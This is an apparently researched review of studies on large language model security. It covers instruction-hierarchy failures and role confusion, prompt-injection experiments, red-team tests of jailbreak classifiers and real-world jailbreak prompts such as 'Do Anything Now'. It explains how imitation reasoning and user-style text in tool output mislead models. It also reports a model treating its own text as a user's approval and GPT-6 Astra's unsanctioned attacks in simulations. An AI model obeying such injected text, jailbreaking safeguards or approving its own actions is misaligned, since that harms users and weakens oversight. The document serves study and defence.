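The system tag gave little protection. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it came in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) than when the same text came as a labelled user message. The models also rarely mentioned that instructions conflicted. Laddha and colleagues found such a mention in at most 2.9% of replies that took a side, so an operator who reads only the answers would seldom notice the problem.

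Agents can receive instructions from many more sources than a simple chatbot. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) marked instructions with up to 12 levels of priority, and GPT-5.4 completed only about 40% of the tasks. The scoring was strict: a model failed the whole task if it broke one instruction that should have taken priority. The priorities were also written into the prompt, so the result is limited evidence about role tags. Still, accuracy fell as the number of levels grew, even without disguised attacks.

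These tests measure which instruction a model follows, but not why. A model may mistake the source of an instruction, or it may identify the source and give it too little weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility in Llama-3.1-8B. The model usually followed the user over the system prompt, yet its internal activity encoded which of the two it would follow. Adjusting that activity raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The experiment covered only four conflicts in one small model.

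### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues argue that models often mistake who is speaking because they infer it largely from how the text sounds, and give the text the authority of the role it resembles. They call this hypothesis role confusion. Relying on style does no harm in ordinary use, when the style matches the tag that marks the speaker's role. Providers control the tags, but anyone can imitate a style, so an attacker can write text that sounds like a different role from the one it is tagged with.

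The team tested the hypothesis with imitations of a model's own reasoning. A model normally acts on the conclusions in its reasoning trace without checking them again, so it should do the same with text that it mistakes for its reasoning. The researchers added imitation reasoning to 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and sent them to six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the imitation reasoning, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, even with standard jailbreaks. With it, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models.

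To test whether the added text worked by persuading the models, the team replaced its plausible justifications with absurd ones. The success rate barely changed, falling from 63% to 60%. The researchers then had another model reword the imitation reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target model. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, with similar falls across the models. Persuasiveness cannot explain this difference, since both versions made the same argument. Rewording may have changed more than style, but the result is still strong evidence that style causes much of the failure.

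The next step was to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The team built role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe trained on real conversations might have learned only that questions tend to come from users. So the researchers took neutral passages from the web and put each one inside five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The passages were identical, so the probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the tag. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, it calculates

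reasoning score(*t*) = *P*(reasoning | *h*ₜ),

and a similar score for each of the other roles.

The team first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning had a high reasoning score, and the user's text and the final answers scored 3% and 5%. The researchers then changed the tags and left the words alone:

| Tags around the conversation | Average reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
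|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

In the last case, the reasoning had a user score of only 2%, although it was inside user tags. In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, users' messages still had user scores of 76% to 88% after the team moved them into tool tags. An agent faces much the same situation when a web page contains a line that sounds like a request from its user.

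The scores also predicted which attacks would work before the model had written anything. The team grouped 626 attempts by reasoning score, using imitation reasoning in original and reworded form. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. They then made 1,000 attempts at ordinary prompt injection, using a web page that contained a command for an agent to send out a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Plain statements about who was speaking could raise the user score, so style is not the only misleading cue.

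The probes provide weaker evidence of cause than the rewording experiment does. They show that style and tags have similar effects on a model's activations and that these effects accompany successful attacks, but they do not prove that the same signal determines whose instructions the model follows. The team probed only open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attack tests with harmful requests covered only OpenAI's models.

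The probes could learn to recognise tags around neutral passages, so the models do register the tags, but other cues can outweigh them. Willison (2026) therefore goes a little too far in taking the study as confirmation that models cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted text.

In a write-up last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues add that leading closed models now mostly resist imitation reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own thinking, without getting better at identifying roles. They also report that Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one, so role confusion can occur without an attacker. An agent that needs permission before it acts could in effect approve its own request this way.

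### Format as well as style

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models with injections that imitated the style and format of a user's message. Some models would refuse a malicious instruction whoever sent it, so the team also measured how often each model obeyed when the instruction came from the user. The table shows the results in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents.

| Model | Obeyed when the user sent the instruction | Obeyed when tool output contained it |
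|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the sender of the instruction made almost no difference. The test favored attackers because it let tool output contain any characters, some of which a real product might filter out. In a second test with everyday office and household tasks, the injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

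These results seem to conflict with Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score in the HiddenLayer tests. The models were different, but the differences between the attacks probably matter more. McCauley and colleagues presented injections in a fixed set of ways, and some of their instructions, such as to leak another customer's details, were suspicious in themselves. In their second test, Edelman and colleagues made ordinary requests appear to come from the user, so the model had little to recognise as an attack.

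The team also asked models directly whether a passage had come from a tool, and varied the cues. Imitation formatting often misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the content of a message hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was misled more by content. Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style therefore fits some models better than others.

### Long conversations and retrieved pages

Longer inputs give a model more chances to misjudge who is speaking. The system prompt normally comes first, and *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models can learn to identify it by its closeness to the start instead of by its tag. Ye and colleagues' probes also gave tokens lower system scores the further they were from the start, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may explain why system prompts become less effective as they get longer. A rule near the end of the garden shop's long system prompt could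 have less effect than the shop expects.

A long conversation also adds messages after the system prompt, and in Laddha and colleagues' experiments, later messages often took precedence over earlier ones. The shop's rules could therefore have less effect after fifty messages, even if the customer never tries to override them. This differs from losing old messages when a conversation exceeds the model's limit, because the rules are still in the input.

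A retrieved page can add thousands of tokens of text from strangers, and an injection needs only a few of them. The tag that marks the page as tool output may be far from the injected line, while the misleading style is in the line itself. Agents may also read many pages in one session, so small risks add up. If 100 pages each contained an injection with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

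Ye and colleagues suggest that a page could influence a model without giving it instructions, for instance if an enthusiastic product description made a shopping agent more enthusiastic. Almost nobody has studied this, though it may be relevant to Grok's tendency to follow the tone of the posts it was answering.

### Training, role perception and outside limits

A model can resist an injection by perceiving that the command is in tool output and therefore has no authority, or by recognising the command as a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues argue that current models depend mainly on recognising attacks, which makes defence a "perpetual whack-a-mole" as attackers find new wordings. They cite earlier work in which human red-teamers approached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Relying on recognition can also lead a model to refuse legitimate requests,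 for example if it treats every upload of a private file as suspect.

The strongest evidence for hierarchy training comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 Mini while another model kept devising new messages to make it break the instruction hierarchy. They used only tasks that a short program could grade. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that AI judges can make mistakes, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user when system and user instructions conflicted. Training on such judgements could teach a model to rank user instructions above system instructions.

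To test the result, OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the retrained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each reply. Retraining modestly lowered the model's score for user preference, from 0.46 to 0.40.

Training reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds. It also helped the model resist kinds of attack absent from its training, including fake system messages, which is hard to explain by memorisation of wording alone. But Guo and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model became better at distinguishing roles or learned broader patterns of attack. Applying role probes before and after training could help settle this.

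Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content. The model then handled new examples of the same kind very well, but it improved only slightly against imitation formatting and not at all against imitations of its own format. Training against imitation formatting did not improve its resistance to misleading content. The team also built a very small model to observe how training changed it. Training against misleading content shifted this model's attention from the words of a message to the markers around it, but the model did not learn to tell real markers from fake ones.

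Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training. Someone still has to decide which text counts as data, which is difficult when a user pastes an article and a request into the same message.

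Software outside the model has an advantage because it can track which channel each token came through. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses this information. A probe estimates which role the model assigns to each token, and the software raises an alarm if the model appears to assign another role to part of a tool's output. The detector separated clean inputs from successful impersonations almost perfectly, but it cannot catch injections that don't impersonate anyone. Like hierarchy training, it also depends on correct tags. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software puts text under a privileged tag, the model's training gives that text more influence. A labelling bug can therefore give a stranger's text the operator's authority.

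Hierarchy training is worthwhile, but an attack success rate of 7% or 12% is too high if one mistake could empty a bank account. Limits on what an agent can do hold even when the model misreads who is speaking. If the garden shop's assistant has no means of sending email, no web page can make it email out customers' addresses. Wallace and colleagues suggested asking users to approve certain actions. Because Claude tends to mistake its own text for a user's, the software should record that approval itself rather than rely on the model to identify it in the conversation.

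Such limits are less effective against jailbreaks that aim only to produce harmful text, because the text itself is the harm. In those cases, an outside check such as a safety classifier has to judge the content.

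## Red-team tests of deployed systems

Developers and governments run red-team tests to find weaknesses in safeguards that may otherwise look sound, and they publish some of the results. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers had spent 1,700 hours on its newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Three months later, government testers found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The gap comes partly from a difference in the strength of the safeguards and partly from differences in how the two teams ran their tests.

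### How a test is run

The attackers can be a company's own staff, outside specialists or members of the public who compete for prizes. Companies also automate much of the testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

Testers often have advantages that a criminal lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Anthropic in which the organisers explained the system's design to the attackers and told them which of their answers had passed. By contrast, someone with no scientific training could hardly check a weapons recipe without trying it. But the rewards may have held testers back. The trial paid for any answer with half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so testers had no financial reason to seek more.

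Red-team tasks have to be ones that the model could do without safeguards. Otherwise, testers may mistake the model's lack of skill for effective safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company wrote cyberattack tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the safeguards were the likely reason.

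### Who decides what counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that, according to a grader, produced the blocked output. Since a test can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model. Suppose a tester asks the garden shop's assistant how to make a banned pesticide, and it replies "Of course!" and then talks about crop rotation. A grader that checks whether the assistant agreed to help would count this as a jailbreak, but one that checks for a usable answer would not.

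In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They ran 11 published attacks on 60 harmful questions against GPT-4o mini, discarded replies containing a stock refusal, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was based on a correct reading of the request and answered it completely. They then ran eight existing graders and their own, JailMeter, on the same replies. The counts below follow from the error rates they report.

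| Grader | Successes counted | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 73 of 330 | 22% |
| JailbreakRadar | 305 of 330 | 92% |
| HarmBench | 112 of 330 | 34% |
| StrongREJECT | 26 of 314 | 8% |
| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard | 0 of 330 | 0% |
| JailMeter | 74 of 330 | 22% |

JailbreakRadar found 72 of the 73 real successes but wrongly counted 233 failures as successes, because it tends to accept any cooperative reply. The grader built on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, found none. It was still right on 78% of the replies, since 257 of the 330 were failures, so a useless grader can have respectable accuracy.

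Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. Llama Guard checks whether a text breaks a safety policy, while the labellers judged whether it answers the request in full. They would count half of a dangerous recipe as a failed attack, but a developer worried about partial leaks might reasonably prefer a grader that counts partial answers as successes. JailMeter also had some advantage, because its designers built it around the standard they used for the labels.

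Success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. When Huang and colleagues regraded the 11 attacks on 12 models with a smaller version of JailMeter, several had much lower success rates than their inventors had reported. These attacks rewrite the harmful request, and they had often changed its meaning so much that the model was answering a different question.

### Repeated tries

The number of attempts matters as much as the grader. If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

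1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A report could truthfully give either figure. Luo and Han (2026) separate the two measures in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. One averages success over all attempts, and the other counts a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. The 0.5% is also realistic, since Sharma and colleagues measured that rate when they replayed a sample of their attackers' prompts against a model with classifiers on both its input and its output.

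Repeated tries are rarely independent, though, and Luo and Han's results show how far from independent they can be. As a baseline, they repeatedly sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to several models, with no jailbreak. The prediction in the table is calculated from the result for 5 tries, on the assumption that every try on every request has the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Requests answered within 5 tries | Predicted for 80 tries | Measured for 80 tries |
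|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16% | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 69% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 56% | 9% |

The models answered a few of the requests fairly often and almost never answered the others. Sending a prompt 200 times to a model that reliably refuses it reveals little more than sending it once.

Human attackers are more likely to succeed than the calculation implies because they learn from each refusal, so their two-hundredth attempt is usually better than their first. Once somebody shares a working method, many people can succeed at once. However, a provider can suspend an account that keeps setting off its classifiers, which cuts the series of attempts short. The true chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

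### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers for a few very dangerous subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published unusually full results on them, including unfavorable ones.

Training starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. (It is separate from the document that describes Claude's character.) The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Software then translates and rewords them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The team also adds harmless material so that the classifiers learn what not to block.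 If a new danger emerges, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier checks the prompt. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

In the trial, a prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for using a single technique to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. This range is why Anthropic gives the total as "over 3,000 hours".

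None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, and nine contained such answers to more than six. When the team required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Some of these passes were weak because attackers had mostly exploited the grader, which compared each answer with a checklist of expected points. Long answers could earn points without being very useful. One report appeared to succeed completely, but this was due to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

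Sharma and colleagues argue that partial resistance still helps because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes independence, which a universal jailbreak removes because the same method works at every step. This is the main reason Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

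The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product people would pay for. Refusing that much also makes a chatbot much easier to defend, so the trial was evidence that the idea could work, but not that it worked in a usable product.

Anthropic then built a version that needs less computing power, covers only chemical weapons and has a much longer list of permitted content. It tested this version with computer-generated attacks instead of human attackers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. The computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. False positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions.

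For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet across eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another had a nearly universal jailbreak but had to supply parts of one answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* records that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. The four shared $55,000.

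Grading errors occurred here too. Anthropic used Claude as the grader, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed 0.26% of all results, so the errors probably didn't affect the outcome much.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers all week, though in a product it could have done so as soon as it noticed a weakness. Still, the computer-generated attacks had suggested that classifiers of this kind stop more than 95% of attempts, and the ones in the challenge lasted five days against people who could learn from their mistakes.

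### The January 2026 version

The 2025 classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, so they could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Attacks that exploit this weakness make the model less capable. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that someone would eventually find an attack that reduces capability even less.

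In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer alongside the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers. The team then reduced the computing needed by screening exchanges with a lighter filter and sending only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

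In the final version, the filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway. By the team's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe watches all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. For those exchanges the system combines two scores:

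final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination beats either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack is a high-risk flaw if, on more than five of the questions, it gets at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that does this on all eight.

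| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest achievement. The refusal rate of one query in 2,000 is also far below the prototype's 44%, though it includes justified refusals as well as false positives.

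The bottom row is weaker evidence of greater robustness than it appears. The final version faced 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If it were as vulnerable as the 2025 type, the expected number of high-risk flaws in that many attempts would be 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none, assuming the flaws are independent. If it were as vulnerable as the version in the row above, that chance would be close to 50%. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and prizes along the way.

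The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. The single high-risk flaw in the final version worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it might well qualify under that looser definition.

According to another footnote, the bounty programme for the version with a first-stage filter that uses little compute also found no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends partly on who does the testing.

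### Attacks designed for the defence

The designer of a defence can usually test it only against existing attacks, while an attacker can study the finished defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that attacks adapted to the defences could bypass most of the twelve published defences it tested. This is strong evidence that stopping old attacks does not make a defence trustworthy. It is weaker evidence about the security of a commercial chatbot, whose provider can combine several defences, watch for attackers and change the system during an attack.

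Results on newer models show the same pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request hardly worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from programs that adjusted each attempt based on the previous one.

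A fixed method can still work if it takes a form that safety training has covered poorly. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same harmful requests in verse and in prose, and found that the models complied more often with the verse. This looks like another case of mismatched generalization. Verse also makes grading harder, because a model may reply in verse that goes along with the request but contains little usable information.

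### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models in partnership with their developers. Its results are much less reassuring than those of the bounty programmes. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

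AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that the newer one took much more effort to jailbreak. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system. Jailbreaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both figures are for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to bypass.

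More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise puts the time needed to jailbreak the latest models at 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider.

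In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's new results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS says the technique started a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. That may be an overstatement, but automation does make the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak a less reliable measure of safety.

The GPT-5.5 result followed in April. OpenAI reports that AISI's jailbreak, which took six hours to develop, worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also says that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing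 campaigns. This shows that it fixed those particular attacks, but is little evidence of what AISI's testers would have found with another six hours.

Anthropic published AISI's interim findings on Fable 5 in June 2026, the same month that a jailbreak report from other researchers led to the model being taken offline for a time. Within a few hours of testing, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still working on the attack when the model was released.

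AISI warns against concluding that Fable 5 was several times harder to break than GPT-5.5, because AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The results fit Anthropic's stated aim of building safeguards that could hold up for several days against top experts. They fit less well with the company's summary that breaking those safeguards is "extremely difficult", unless one counts only complete, long attacks.

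AISI's blog posts from September and October 2026 cover other problems, such as unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. None of their titles mentions a jailbreak test of a newer model.

### The cost of a jailbreak and how often users succeed

A successful red-team test proves that a failure exists and gives a rough estimate of the time, money or computing needed to find it. The estimate is useful to a developer because safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break will stop many people who would get past a ten-minute obstacle. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff. But the estimate applies only to the first discovery, since the next person may need only a minute if the finder publishes the method.

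None of these tests measures how often ordinary users jailbreak a chatbot. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers had about five high-risk flaws per million attempts, but all the attempts came from people trying to break it, on eight questions Anthropic had chosen, so multiplying that rate by the number of messages Claude receives in a day would produce a meaningless figure. The share of real traffic that the classifiers refuse doesn't measure how often users succeed either, because it includes harmless requests and leaves out the jailbreaks that got through.

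Ordinary users may also rely on methods that experts gave up long ago. Luo and Han tried three well-known role-play prompts, including "Do Anything Now", with five attempts per request. The prompts never worked on GPT-4o and worked on at most 1% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4. Asking directly for the forbidden material worked more often, on 7% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

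## What records of real use show about jailbreaking

Evidence about jailbreaking outside red-team tests comes from prompts that people post online, conversations they agree to share, surveys, interviews and figures that providers publish. Most of the detailed records date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were easier to jailbreak, and each covers an unusual group of people or a narrow part of what they do.

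### Jailbreak prompts shared in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. Three people independently checked 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

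Most of the people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 632 shared only one jailbreak, while 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers over 250 days and adapted them as newer models came out.

The team sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. On average, families with fewer than nine prompts lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that people imitated the prompts that worked, while the rest soon vanished. New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about three weeks later. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. A collection like this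 therefore misses some of the people most serious about jailbreaking.

From September 2023, more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks appeared on websites, and some users offered a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service. The original "Do Anything Now" family disappeared after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. Its successors combined several tricks and grew longer. The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt, though longer jailbreaks did not clearly work better.

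To test the prompts, the team wrote 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. It combined each question with five prompts from each of the 11 large families and tried every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. An answer counted as a success only if it dealt with the actual question. The table shows the results for three versions of GPT-3.5.

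| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the 13 areas included legal advice and political lobbying, which the model discussed freely. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of the plain questions and 51.7% of those with a jailbreak. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Some of them gave the model a role so narrow that it declined to write campaign emails.

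Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. That doesn't prove it worked on ChatGPT the whole time, but the June results are nearly the same as those for March, so the prompts as a group still worked after one update.

With the November version, the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts fell below 10%. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the old jailbreaks. OpenAI had apparently made it recognise the prompts themselves, whatever the user was asking for. Light rewording brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%, and three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

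None of this measures how many people used the prompts. Jailbreaks made up 9% of the collection, but that figure depends on which forums the team chose, and some of those existed only for sharing jailbreaks. Forum posts also skew towards what people want to show off. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, a post for a security company, Stevens reports jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram up to July 2026 and recalls that many of the early prompts didn't work.

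### Conversations with free chatbots

Two research groups learned what people type to chatbots by offering free access, with no account required, in exchange for the conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran web pages connected to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. They released 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million conversations in five months on a site where visitors could compare 25 models.

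Zhao and colleagues searched for seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online and counted 9,845 uses. If each use was in a separate conversation, that is just under 1% of all conversations. The success rate ranged from 16% to 71% depending on the prompt, for a total of roughly 5,100 successes, or 0.5% of conversations. At most 1,297 addresses, well under 1%, used any of the seven. One prompt was used 3,903 times by 211 people, or about 18 times each, so a few persistent users accounted for much of the jailbreaking.

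"Do Anything Now" had the lowest success rate of the seven prompts, but the comparison is not quite fair. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when automated tools flagged the reply as toxic, so a polite, accurate guide to fraud could count as a failure. Several of the other prompts had names that suggest they were for writing erotica, which the tools may have been more likely to flag.

Searching for known prompts also misses the ones that users invent. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for these in both collections, starting with single exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. The researchers filtered out plain harmful requests by giving the prompts to a model with light safety training and keeping only those that still drew a harmful reply. This left 16,854 prompts, including 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, or 0.8% of that collection.

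GPT-4 then identified the tactics in each prompt, and software grouped the tactics into 5,688 clusters. Broadly, users varied the style, the layout, the genre of writing they asked for and the context they claimed. The average prompt combined about six tactics, although nobody had asked these users to attempt jailbreaks. GPT-4 may have overcounted, since it also found about two tactics per prompt in ordinary safety-training data. Even so, users did much more than paste in well-known jailbreak prompts.

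Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled the two collections with four smaller ones to get 2.2 million conversations. They counted a conversation as a failed jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic (73,941 cases) and as a successful one if both sides were (36,288 cases), whatever the user intended. These conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary ones by measures such as vocabulary and predictability. They concluded that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become in practice.

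This conclusion is doubtful because they count any obscene request that the model grants as a successful jailbreak, and blunt requests are naturally simple. Their findings on change over time are more convincing. In WildChat, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, attribute the drop to an OpenAI update.

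People who chat on a free research page are probably not typical users. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in collections of chats, notes that anonymous public platforms usually attract more jailbreak attempts than commercial services like ChatGPT. But knowing that researchers will publish their conversations may deter some people. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where some of the traffic may have come from scripts.

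### Who tries, and why

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people who posted jailbreaks most actively and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Few were women, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

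Most of them jailbroke models for enjoyment, in their own time. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were curious about what the models could do, and some treated a forbidden topic as a challenge in a game. Others had professional reasons, including one who hoped to be hired to do it. Others liked the attention a successful post brought.

Many also worried about the harm chatbots might do and wanted to expose their weaknesses before anyone relied on them. One participant wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control, which is the closest thing to protest in the published interviews.

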